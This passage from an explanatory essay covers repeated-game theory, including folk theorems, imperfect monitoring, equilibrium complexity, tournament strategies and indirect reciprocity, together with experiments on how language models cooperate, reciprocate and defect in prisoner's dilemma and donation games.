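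B's cooperation is worth 2 points to A, so at δ = 0.9 the expected return is 0.9 × 2 × 0.556 = 1 point, which is what A gives up by cooperating. A is therefore indifferent between cooperating and defecting, whatever B has recorded, and loses nothing by following the same rule as B. Two agents that both follow the rule cooperate in about 99% of rounds. Michele Piccione, and separately Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki, developed such equilibria in 2002.

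The exact indifference is also a weakness, because if the true δ is 0.89, A gains slightly less from cooperating than it gives up and should always defect. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) studies a stricter kind of equilibrium, whose strategies must stay optimal for all δ close enough to 1. A folk theorem still holds under perfect monitoring, but with private monitoring and independent errors, the only such equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection in every round. This seems serious for artificial agents, because their δ is an estimate of when a partner will break down or leave. Under the ordinary definition of equilibrium, however, Sugaya proved a folk theorem for private monitoring, using rather elaborate strategies.

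Agents can also compare notes. Olivier Compte, and Michihiro Kandori with Hitoshi Matsushima, showed in 1998 that announcing private observations can restore cooperation, as long as the strategies give nobody a reason to lie. (Matters are different when partners keep changing, because an agent then needs information about strangers.)

### Can agents compute an equilibrium?

Finding an equilibrium of a single round is already hard in general, even with two players. Computer scientists have proved the problem complete for PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution, though known general methods may take exponentially many steps to find it. "Complete" means that an efficient algorithm for this problem would give efficient algorithms for every problem in the class. *On Existence and Computational Complexity of Quasi-strict Equilibria* (2026) uses this result to prove that finding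 a refined type of equilibrium is also PPAD-complete.

Repetition makes the task easier when there are two players. Michael Littman and Peter Stone published an efficient algorithm for this case in 2005. It first computes each player's minmax payoff, which is a linear programming problem when there is only one opponent. It then searches for pairs of average payoffs that give both players more than their minmax payoffs, and picks the pair with the largest product of gains, which is (2, 2) in the running game. It outputs a schedule of moves that yields these averages, with a punishment long enough to deter players from departing from it. Burkov and Chaib-draa single it out because most other algorithms for repeated games produced equilibria like permanent defection.

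The advantage disappears with three or more players. *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2007) proves that finding even an approximate equilibrium of a three-player repeated game is intractable unless every problem in PPAD has an efficient randomised algorithm. The proof turns any two-player game into a three-player game whose equilibria, even when it is repeated, correspond to those of the original game played once.

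A construction of this kind adds an observer who names one of the two players and an alternative action. If the alternative would have done better, that player pays the observer the difference, and if it would have done worse, the observer pays the player. Each player can avoid losing by choosing a best reply, and the observer can do so by naming the best alternative. Payoffs always sum to zero, so all three get zero in equilibrium. Nobody then has a surplus that the others could threaten to take away, so the two players must choose best replies to each other in every round, as in a one-off game.

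Borgs and colleagues point out that the result also means no computationally efficient learning rule can always be a best reply to itself in general games with three or more players. An agent whose opponents all use an efficient rule may do better with a different strategy.

Joseph Halpern, Rafael Pass and Lior Seeman replied in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2019) that an approximate equilibrium can be computed in polynomial time if the players too have limited computing power, can remember things between rounds, and can use public-key encryption. Several punishers can do more harm if they coordinate their random moves, but only if the target can't predict them. Encryption lets the punishers agree on a secret key in full view of the target, and a target with limited computing power can't work out what they will do next.

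No result from 2026 overturns this picture, though several are relevant to its assumptions. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT needs time exponential in the number of variables. Lance Fortnow stresses in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the algorithm doesn't speed up all hard problems. It gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, for instance, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

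The sharpest lower bounds for finding equilibria assume a separate version of the hypothesis for PPAD. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* that the refutation doesn't directly contradict that version, whose original wording already allows for savings of this size. They proved that, if it holds, no polynomial-time algorithm can find even very rough approximate equilibria of one-off games once there are enough players.

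A proof of a statement called PCP for PPAD, which earlier papers had to assume, also strengthens the case for hardness. It appears in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of AI-generated results. One of the earlier papers, Golowich's *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (2026), used this assumption to show that a search method from 2003 is close to the best possible for approximate two-player equilibria. Halving the tolerated error roughly quadruples the exponent in that method's running time. Golowich's bound now depends only on the PPAD version of the exponential time hypothesis.

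A proof that P equals NP would, in theory, make all these searches easy. The question is still open, and Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) warns readers not to expect AI to settle it soon. There is a more immediate threat to the encryption that Halpern, Pass and Seeman rely on. Ben-Sasson's *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (2026) describes an algorithm from Anthropic that could in theory solve some of the puzzles behind encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Government agencies said that recent AI advances pose no "immediate and widespread threat to cryptography", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Parekh's *AI* (2026). The theorem requires only that one secure scheme exist, so the failure of a particular scheme wouldn't invalidate it.

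### Which limits matter for software agents

Limited computing power is probably the least serious of the three problems. The hardness results concern a general method for solving any payoff table, and agents rarely need one. In the three-player public goods game, for example, grim sustains contributions when δ ≥ (2 − 1.5)/(2 − 1) = 1/2, a condition that takes one line of algebra to check. The hardness results matter more for agents that must work out strategies from scratch in large, unfamiliar games.

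A known end makes cooperation harder for agents with fixed contracts or budgets, since software can track how many rounds remain. Whoever sets the rules can often remove this problem by ending the interaction at random, with no maximum number of rounds. Where that isn't possible, cooperation depends largely on whether agents defect in the last round and expect others to do the same. Whether language models do so has to be tested by experiment.

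Of these limits, imperfect monitoring seems the most likely to matter in practice. Two programs on one platform can share an exact log of every move, which is as close to perfect monitoring as any real setting gets. Programs on different platforms may each have only their own log, and someone may have deleted or forged entries. The alarm condition above gives a rough guide to how much error cooperation can survive. At δ = 0.9, an otherwise perfect shared record can miss up to 89% of defections at random and still deter cheating, but it can tolerate false alarms in at most 44% of rounds. False alarms also trigger undeserved punishments, so an outsider who wanted to break up cooperation would do better to forge defections than to hide them.

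Deletions are rarely random, however. An agent that can erase all its own defections faces no deterrent. Digital signatures make it hard to forge another agent's messages, but they don't stop an agent from withholding a message or claiming that one never arrived. An exact log of actions also doesn't cover everything that matters to a partner. A program can record precisely when it delivered a report, but the partner still has to judge from the report, with some error, whether the program checked the figures.

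## Which strategies keep cooperation going, and do language models play them?

Many plans besides grim and the one-round penance can sustain cooperation in the running game, and an agent usually has to pick one without knowing its partner's. In 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod studied this problem by asking game theorists to send him programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and playing them all against each other.

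### Axelrod's tournaments

Fourteen programs entered, and Axelrod added one that moved at random. Each pair played 200 rounds. A lone defector got 5 points, mutual cooperators 3 each, mutual defectors 1 each and a lone cooperator 0. Many later experiments use the same payoffs. The grim threshold for these payoffs is 1/2, the same as in the running game.

Tit for tat, the simplest entry, won. Submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, it cooperates first, then copies its partner's previous move. Axelrod published the results, invited new entries and received 62. Games in this second tournament ended at random, so entrants couldn't plan for a last round, and tit for tat won again. Axelrod attributed its success to four properties: it is never the first to defect (he called this being "nice"), it retaliates at once, it forgives as soon as its partner cooperates, and its strategy is easy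 for other programs to recognize.

Tit for tat never outscores its partner in a match. In the running game, it finishes level or up to 3 points behind. It won on total points because it and many different partners both scored well, while more aggressive programs scored badly against each other.

It is unclear how far this result generalises, because it depended on which other programs entered. Axelrod noted that tit for two tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second, where it came 24th because other programs exploited its delay in retaliating. In 2015 Amnon Rapoport, Darryl Seale and Andrew Colman reanalysed the first tournament and found that tit for tat's success depended on the format, the scoring criterion and the payoffs. In 2025 Vincent Knight and colleagues reran the surviving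 programs from the second tournament. Tit for tat still came first, but the original field was especially favourable to it.

Nikoleta Glynatsi, Knight and Marc Harper ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments, with and without errors, and reported in 2024 that none did well everywhere. The best performers were still nice, quick to retaliate and generous. Axelrod had also advised players not to be envious or too clever, but the best strategies were slightly envious and fairly complicated. In a 2004 anniversary tournament, a team from Southampton took the top places with programs that recognised each other by their opening moves. Most of them then sacrificed their own scores to raise those of a few teammates.

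### Recovering from one mistake

Suppose two agents, A and B, use the same strategy and have been cooperating, but A defects by mistake in round 1. Each cell shows A's move, then B's (C for cooperate, D for defect).

| Both agents play | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim | D, C | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| Tit for tat | D, C | C, D | D, C | C, D |
| Generous tit for tat, if A forgives in round 3 | D, C | C, D | C, C | C, C |
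| Win-stay lose-shift | D, C | D, D | C, C | C, C |

Under tit for tat, the agents take turns punishing each other after a mistake, until another mistake either restores cooperation or leads to mutual defection. However rare mistakes are, the agents cooperate only half the time in the long run, and each averages 1.5 points per round instead of 2.

The retaliation isn't credible either. At δ = 0.8, if B retaliates in round 2, its payoffs then alternate between 3 and 0, and it expects 8.3 points in total. If it forgives the defection, it expects 10. In the running game, B does better by forgiving at any δ above 1/2.

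Generous tit for tat forgives each defection with some probability g. If g is too high, the partner can defect and mostly get away with it. The limit comes from the same calculation as for agents with separate records. A's cooperation now raises the chance that B cooperates next round by 1 − g, so it pays when

2δ(1 − g) ≥ 1, or g ≤ 1 − 1/(2δ).

In the running game, the strategy can therefore forgive up to half of all defections when δ is close to 1, and up to 37.5% when δ = 0.8. After a mistake, the feud lasts an average of two more rounds with g = 1/3 and nine more with g = 10%, a common setting in tournaments.

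An agent playing win-stay lose-shift repeats its last move if it earned 2 or 3 and switches if it earned 0 or 1. After the mistake, A has earned 3 and defects again, while B has earned 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1 and switch back to cooperation. The pair loses 3 points in total from the mistake, the same as the average loss under generous tit for tat with g = 1/3. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund reported in 1993 that win-stay lose-shift often took over simulated populations in which agents made errors.

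Win-stay, lose-shift keeps giving defectors another chance. Against a constant defector, it alternates between payoffs of 0 and 1, while the defector gets 3 and 1. In the running game, this weakness is just enough to stop it from being an equilibrium. A player who defects once gets 3 and then 1 before cooperation resumes, for a discounted total of 3 + δ. Cooperating in those two rounds would give 2 + 2δ, which is less whenever δ is below 1. The strategy does better when cooperating requires a smaller sacrifice relative to the benefit it provides. In a donation game where a player gives up 1 to give the other player 5, it is an equilibrium once δ reaches 1/4.

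### Why no fixed strategy is safe against every mixture

In 1987 Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum proved that no pure strategy (one that never randomises) is evolutionarily stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma if δ is high enough. For every such strategy, some mixture of rare newcomers can become more common in a population that plays it.

Tit for tat illustrates this. The new strategies here are tit for two tats and suspicious tit for tat, which defects in the first round and then copies its partner. The table gives the row strategy's expected total payoff in the running example at δ = 0.8.

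| | Against tit for tat | Against tit for two tats | Against suspicious tit for tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit for tat** | 10 | 10 | 6.7 |
| **Tit for two tats** | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| **Suspicious tit for tat** | 8.3 | 11 | 5 |

Tit for tat and tit for two tats always cooperate with each other, so neither outperforms the other when no other strategies are present. But when they meet the suspicious strategy, which opens by defecting, tit for tat gets into a cycle of retaliation, while tit for two tats keeps cooperating. Tit for two tats therefore spreads as long as a few suspicious agents keep appearing. The suspicious strategy does poorly at first, but it spreads too once tit for two tats is common, because it earns 11 against tit for two tats, which earns only 10 against itself.

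The general argument is similar. When agents that share a strategy play each other, certain histories never occur, so a second strategy can respond differently to those histories without lowering its payoff. A third strategy then produces one of those histories and rewards the different response.

Lorberbaum extended the result in 1994 to strategies that randomise, but Boyd had shown in 1989 that mistakes can restore stability. If mistakes sometimes produce every possible history, responding differently to any of them can lower a strategy's score. The theorem doesn't predict that cooperation will collapse, since tit for two tats cooperates more than the strategy it displaces. It means that a strategy's score depends on its opponents, which matters when interpreting experiments on language models.

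### Do language models reciprocate?

In early experiments, language models were cooperative but often unforgiving. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 cooperated at least as much as a typical person in games of 100 rounds, but GPT-4 defected for good after the other player defected once.

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Ten of the games measure cooperation: four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games and three others. Most games lasted ten rounds. The prompt gave the rules, the number of rounds and the full history, and used arbitrary letters to label the options. Sixteen models, most of them smaller, played each other, themselves and fixed programs such as tit for tat, five times per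 pairing. Nine frontier models played only the fixed programs, once each.

Average cooperation over the ten games ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. These two models had different opponents, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Nor is 100% the natural benchmark, since tit for tat itself would score well below that in a field with constant defectors. (In the harshest prisoner's dilemma, where a lone defector gets 7, taking turns even beats steady cooperation, by 3.5 points per round to 3.)

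Each model's response to its partner's last move is more informative. The table also gives cooperation in the last two rounds.

| Model | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.7% | 8.8% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
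| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Apart from GPT-5 Nano, these models reciprocate, and they forgive far less often than generous tit for tat could while still deterring defection. Affonso compares the Claude models to tit for tat and the Gemini 3 models to grim, because the Gemini 3 models forgive less than 3% of defections. But the forgiveness rate can't distinguish the two strategies, since neither cooperates straight after a defection. Tit for tat differs from grim in cooperating again once the partner does. Llama 3.3 70B did the reverse of reciprocating, cooperating 14.3% of the time after cooperation and 22.2% after defection.

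Cooperation also changed sharply between model generations. It fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. In Google's Flash models it rose, from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5% for Gemini 2.5 and 56.8% for Gemini 3. Larger models don't follow these trends. Cooperation rose from 23.0% for GPT-5.3 to 48.4% for GPT-5.4, and fell from 56.2% for Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A company's upgraded agent may therefore treat the same partners quite differently. Extrapolating from these figures to models released since mid-2026 would be risky.

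### What last-round cooperation shows

In the last round, a player's partner can no longer reward cooperation, and people cooperate only 10% to 20% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of games and Gemini 3 Pro in none. Affonso suggests that the Claude models treat cooperation as valuable in itself, while the Gemini 3 models build up trust and then exploit it. He acknowledges that the Claude models may instead not be inclined to apply backward induction.

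Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated about as often in round 10 as in round 9, perhaps only because it copied its partner's last move and ignored the round number. Its written reasons mention fairness and mutual benefit, but these may not be what produced its choices. It would help to look at last rounds in which the partner has just defected. An agent that cares enough about its partner's points would still cooperate, but one that copies its partner, or returns fair treatment for fair treatment, would not.

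The 0% for Gemini 3 Pro shows that it took account of the last round, but not that it had planned a betrayal from the start. Its opponents were fixed programs, and the best play against tit for tat or grim over ten rounds is to cooperate nine times and then defect. In the running game this earns 21 points, compared with 20 for cooperating throughout.

Gemini 3 defected in the last round of one experiment, but the same model family can behave differently in another. De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, had models play 20-round games against scripted partners. They told the models whether the partner had a cooperative or competitive reputation, and showed them a picture of the partner's face after each round. With generous partners, Claude 4.6 Sonnet always cooperated in the last round and GPT-5.2 always defected.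 Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a cooperative reputation. If the reputation was competitive, it cooperated more when the partner's expressions had been friendly.

De Melo and colleagues also checked whether the models understood the payoffs, using a game in which cooperating is best for each player whatever the other does. Older models such as GPT-4o cooperated only about 60% of the time, so some of their choices in the prisoner's dilemma probably reflected confusion. The newer models cooperated every time, even with partners they usually defected against in the prisoner's dilemma. This makes it less likely that Claude cooperated in the last round because it misread the payoffs.

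All of this applies only if the model knows which round is the last. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects its first version on this point. Models had cooperated in roughly 90% of choices through all 15 rounds. The first version compared this with what backward induction predicts, but the prompt had never told the models when the game would end.

### Do models respond to a shorter future?

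Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, varied the chance that a match would end after each round. They started with 24 agents, two copies each of ten classical strategies and two language models. After each of five phases, strategies that scored above average gained copies and weak ones lost them. With Axelrod's payoffs, cooperation is risk dominant when δ, the chance of another round, is at least 3/5. The first two rows below meet this condition, while in the third cooperation is not an equilibrium.

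| Chance of ending each round | δ | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Gemini responded as the theory predicts and GPT-4o mini did not. In the tournament where matches had a 75% chance of ending after each round, GPT-4o mini never defected first and was extinct by the third phase, while Gemini ended with 16 of the 24 places. When the chance was 25%, the population didn't change. Rounding may explain much of that, because a strategy with two copies had to score about 12% above average to gain a third. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so the population results in particular could have come out differently.

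The models wrote a short reason before each move. In a coded sample from the tournament with a 75% chance of ending after each round, nearly all of Gemini's reasons mentioned how long the match might last, compared with three of ten from GPT-4o mini. In one of those three, GPT-4o mini noted the high chance of ending but cooperated anyway because this could build trust if the game went on. Gemini once miscalculated the expected length as 4 rounds instead of 1.33, and cooperated. Four rounds is the expected length when the chance of ending is 25%, and Gemini usually cooperated under that condition. Payne and Alloui-Cros take this as a sign that the reasoning drives the choice. It is suggestive, but it is a single case, and the rest of their evidence is correlational.

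Model size may also matter. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a model with 32 billion parameters cooperated more when the prompt gave a chance that the game would continue than when it gave a fixed end, while smaller models did not respond to the difference. The larger model still showed no sign of backward induction as a fixed end approached.

### Forgiveness, errors and long memories

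Models can forgive too much as well as too little. With Axelrod's payoffs, generous tit for tat can forgive at most a third of defections without giving its partner a reason to defect. In another tournament, Payne and Alloui-Cros matched three language models against each other, random players and a program that infers its opponent's strategy. After being exploited, Claude 3 Haiku cooperated in the next round 63% of the time, GPT-4o mini 47% and Gemini 9%. A partner that knew these rates could have profited by defecting against Claude or GPT-4o mini. All three models still cooperated in more than 90% of their moves, and Gemini finished with six copies, Claude with five and GPT-4o mini with three.

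Forgiveness also rose when there was more noise. When the organisers kept putting a random player back into the population, Gemini's rate of cooperating after being exploited went from 3.4% to 11.0%, and GPT-4o mini's from 15.5% to 23.4%.

Language models can also write complete strategies, which then compete as programs. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked four models for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, using three styles of prompt. He then simulated selection in populations of 12 until one attitude had taken over. When the three attitudes started in equal numbers, aggressive strategies won 2% to 27% of the time, always less than the third expected by chance. Flipping 10% of moves at random raised the range to 14% to 40%, with an increase for every model and prompt.

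Models from different developers differed here too. *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), a follow-up on four Chinese models, found that aggressive strategies took over in 1% of runs for Qwen3-Max and 9% for DeepSeek V4 Pro under the standard prompt. These figures measure how well a model's aggressive strategies do against its cooperative ones, not how aggressive the model is, because it wrote each type of strategy on request. Qwen3-Max's aggressive programs earned so little largely because they never cooperated.

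A good strategy also has to notice when a partner changes. Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entered language models against 240 classical strategies and reported that the models did at least as well as the best of these. In a second experiment, the partner switched strategy partway through. According to the paper's table, the models took 3.7 rounds to adjust and people took 5.4, but elsewhere the paper describes the models as slower. There were only ten human participants, and the models' reported average of 4.25 points per round against fixed strategies is too high for their reported cooperation rate of 81%, which allows at most about 3.4. The experiment is therefore weak evidence on whether models adapt faster than people.

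Long memories can make cooperation harder to restore. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, had copies of seven open-weight models play four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of continuing after each round. They varied how many past rounds a model could see. Cooperation fell as the visible history grew in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. Most of the models kept cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, but GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate fell from 92% with two visible rounds to 21% with 80.

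A player using tit for tat needs to remember only one round. When a model sees 80 rounds, an old defection and the retaliation that followed stay in the prompt after they have stopped mattering, so a short memory has some of the same effect as forgiveness. When Liu and colleagues replaced the history with an equally long record of cooperation, cooperation largely recovered, which shows that the record's content mattered, not just its length. They also trained one model, Mistral-7B, on examples of reasoning about long-term consequences. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rose by 15 to 79 percentage points, depending on the game. The training examples came from a public goods game and 98% of them ended in cooperation, so part of what the model learned may have been simply to cooperate rather than to think ahead.

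## Can reputation sustain cooperation among agents that rarely meet twice?

Tit for tat and similar strategies require the same partners to meet again. A software agent that buys data from one seller today and another tomorrow may never meet either again, so neither seller can reward or punish it later. The alternative is indirect reciprocity, in which agents help those known to have helped others. This requires someone other than the victim to learn what an agent did and act on it.

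### A public record

Suppose that the agents in a large group play the donation game and change partners every round. One agent in each pair, the donor, can pay c to give the other, the recipient, a benefit b. The agents alternate between the two roles. Everyone sees every choice, and all help stops for good once anyone refuses. A donor that helps then expects to pay now, receive next round, pay again, and so on:

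−c + δb − δ²c + δ³b − … = (δb − c)/(1 − δ²).

A donor that refuses gets 0 from then on, so helping is at least as good when

δ ≥ c/b.

In the running game, where b = 2 and c = 1, the threshold is 1/2, the same as for two permanent partners. With a public record, strangers can impose the same loss on a defector that the victim would have imposed at their next meeting, so changing partners doesn't make cooperation harder.

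Ending all help is a drastic punishment, since one faulty agent could end cooperation for the whole group. Punishing only the offender would be better.

### Image scoring and its flaw

In 1998 Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed image scoring as a simple way for reputation to sustain cooperation among agents that rarely meet twice. An agent's score rises when it helps and falls when it refuses, and donors help only recipients with good scores. The recipient's reputation doesn't affect how the donor's score changes, so refusing to help an agent with a bad score still lowers the donor's own. According to *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, later theorists found that image scoring can't keep cooperation stable once agents make mistakes.

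The flaw is that refusing to help a defector lowers the refuser's own score. With δ = 0.8, a donor that refuses a known defector saves 1 point now, but its next donor will see the refusal and withhold a benefit of 2, worth 1.6 today, so the donor does better by helping. If every donor reasons this way, defectors get as much help as anyone else.

Wolitzky gives a more general version, which applies when both agents choose at the same time and records list only an agent's own past actions. In the running game, a good record must be worth at least 1 point to make an agent cooperate with a cooperator, and at most 1 point to make the same agent defect on a defector. Both conditions hold only if the record is worth exactly 1 point, and then the agent is indifferent between cooperating and defecting. The same fragile balance appeared when two fixed partners kept separate records.

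### The leading eight

A better rule also depends on whom the agent refused to help. In 2004 Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched all the rules that label agents good or bad based on the donor's action and both agents' previous labels. Eight of them, now called the leading eight, keep cooperation stable when everyone shares the same labels. The table shows the donor's new label.

| | Recipient is good | Recipient is bad |
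|---|---|---|
| **Good donor helps** | good | either |
| **Good donor refuses** | bad | good |
| **Bad donor helps** | good | either |
| **Bad donor refuses** | bad | either |

Three entries can be either "good" or "bad", which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rules. The most lenient, simple standing, puts "good" in all three, so a donor becomes bad only by refusing a good recipient. A donor that does this saves c now but loses b next round, and can then restore its label by helping someone. The condition for cooperation is again δ ≥ c/b. A donor that refuses a bad recipient saves c and loses nothing, so donors are willing to punish. The punishment is essentially the one-round penance that two fixed partners can use, except that a stranger carries it out.

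The record doesn't need labels. Wolitzky describes a system that stores only what both agents did in each past encounter. In the running game, an agent is in good standing if all its encounters ended in mutual cooperation or mutual defection. Two agents in good standing cooperate, and in every other pair, both defect. An agent that punishes an offender therefore keeps its standing, because both defect.

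Even a record that lists only an agent's own actions can be enough to sustain cooperation if agents may refuse to deal with each other. An agent gains nothing by refusing a partner that is about to cooperate, so observers don't need to judge whether a refusal was justified. The option to refuse seems easy for a software marketplace to provide.

More detailed records can also undermine cooperation. Wolitzky reports a result by V. Bhaskar and Caroline Thomas about lenders who see each borrower's last T repayments. A lender has no reason to refuse a borrower whose only default is about to drop off the list, so a default is punished for only T − 1 periods. The same argument then cuts the punishment to T − 2 periods, and so on, until no default is punished. Cooperation returns if lenders see only whether the borrower defaulted in the last T periods.

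In groups, an agent has to judge several others at once. In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed a three-player public goods game, in which the leading eight become 128 rules. Under all of them, an agent should contribute if both others are good, and a good agent should withhold its contribution if exactly one is bad. These 128 rules remain stable with a multiplier as low as 1.1, where every other cooperative rule fails. With 12 of them, however, a group that starts with too many bad labels can get stuck with nearly everyone labelled bad. Wei and colleagues also asked language models to judge such cases. Given more social information, the models moved towards punishing by defection but didn't follow the rule fully.

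### When observers disagree

The leading eight assume that everyone agrees on who is good. If each agent keeps its own labels instead, one mistake can cause disagreements about several agents. Suppose B misreads C's help as a refusal and labels C bad. When they next meet, B refuses to help C, which is justified by B's labels. Everyone else still considers C good, so they label B bad for refusing. If A then refuses to help B, B labels A bad, because B still considers itself good.

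*Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) simulated populations of 50 agents that imitated those with higher payoffs. The agents could follow one of the leading eight strategies, always help or always refuse. Helping reduced the helper's payoff by 1 and raised the recipient's by 5. Observers saw 90% of encounters and misread 5% of those.

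Four of the eight rules, including simple standing, were in use less than 1% of the time. Under these four, a bad agent that refuses another bad agent becomes good, so once defectors are common, they can restore each other's reputations. A fifth rule was in use half the time, but its followers came to see everyone as bad and never helped. Two more were in use 30% and 24% of the time, and only consistent standing did well, at 89%. Even then, populations rarely cooperated more than about 65% of the time, because agents took so long to settle one disagreement that others arose.

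In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (2023), Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues proposed replacing the labels "good" and "bad" with graded scores, so that one misreading no longer reverses an agent's reputation. Hilbe and colleagues suggest that rules that fail when opinions are private may still sustain full cooperation if agents discuss what they saw. If a platform publishes a single score for each agent, agents no longer disagree about labels, but they all share the platform's mistakes.

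### Punishment without records

Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, proved that a community can in principle sustain cooperation with no record of past behavior, even if each agent knows only what happened to itself. Each agent cooperates until a partner defects on it, and then defects on everyone. Defection therefore spreads from partner to partner and eventually reaches the agent that started it.

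In the running game, an agent that starts such a wave gains 1 point each time it meets a partner that is still cooperating and loses 1 point each time it meets one that has switched. The number of switched agents roughly doubles each round at first, so in a group of 100 about half have switched after six rounds. The threat deters defection if δ is at least 0.69 in a group of four, about 0.89 in a group of 100 and about 0.95 in a group of 10,000. With a public record, a δ of 1/2 is enough in a group of any size.

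A victim might not carry out the threat. Pei (2023) explains in *Lecture 16* that an agent that sees a defection in the first round knows that almost everyone else is still cooperating. It may prefer to absorb the loss and keep cooperating, which slows the spread of defection. Kandori showed that the threat is credible if a lone cooperator loses enough, but the loss required can become implausibly large as the group grows.

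Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, solved this by making the punishment milder. After each round, a public random signal may trigger an amnesty, after which all agents cooperate again. Ellison sets the frequency of amnesties so that an agent is just indifferent between cooperating and starting a wave of defection. Once a wave has begun, one more defector makes less difference, so victims prefer to defect too. In the running game with 100 agents and δ = 0.99, this means an amnesty after about one round in ten. The amnesties also keep rare accidental defections from ending cooperation permanently.

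*Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, the 2026 study of gossip among language model agents, contains a proposition that seems to contradict Kandori. It says that if only the donor and recipient see the donor's choice, constant defection is the only subgame perfect equilibrium, however patient the agents are. The difference is an assumption in the proof that other agents respond only to public information. A victim therefore can't pass a defection on, and passing it on is the whole of Kandori's mechanism. The study also rules out second meetings, but that only stops the victim from retaliating in person. (Endless rounds without second meetings require an unlimited supply of partners. In a population that large, a wave of defection would come back too late to matter, so the conclusion holds there for a different reason.)

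### A few unreliable members

Ellison's amnesties protect against accidents, but some agents may defect every time because they are broken or badly designed. Wolitzky argues that such agents make the optimistic results misleading for large societies.

Suppose that each of 10,000 anonymous agents has a 1% chance of being a constant defector. The group will contain about 100 of them, give or take 10. If a normal agent starts defecting all the time, the group behaves as if it had one more constant defector, which makes little difference. The agent therefore gains from defecting and suffers almost no consequences, and the same is true for every other normal agent. Sugaya and Wolitzky proved that as such a group grows, average payoffs in any Nash equilibrium fall towards the mutual defection payoff, however patient its members are.

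Recognising partners isn't enough to sustain cooperation in a large group. With δ = 0.99, an agent can expect about 100 more rounds, so in a group of 10,000 its chance of meeting a particular partner again is about 1%. Each encounter reveals one action by one agent, so learning about everyone would take thousands of rounds. Sugaya and Wolitzky proved that cooperation collapses in this case too, unless agents have another source of information. Cooperation becomes possible again if partners can talk before they act and share their opinions of everyone else. In large groups, it then depends on personal records and communication, and much less on the collective punishments in Kandori's and Ellison's models.

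### Gossip among language models

Shuhui Zhu and colleagues tested this kind of communication in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*. In their donation game, only the recipient sees what the donor did, and the recipient then posts a public message about the donor. They proved that backward induction rules out cooperation if the number of rounds is known, even with a complete public record. If the game has no known end and δ ≥ c/b, cooperation can be an equilibrium with either a public record or the recipients' messages.

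The strategy in the proof for gossip, however, has the same flaw as image scoring. Donors refuse to help anyone reported for refusing, and recipients report every refusal. A donor that punishes therefore gets a bad report itself and would do better to help. The theorem still holds if agents judge the reports by simple standing.

In the experiments, the threshold c/b was only 1/5. Each model was prompted to maximise its own long-run payoff, with a discount factor of 0.99 and no fixed end. Recipients chose one of five tones for their messages, from praise to harsh criticism. The table gives the share of donors who helped.

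| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |

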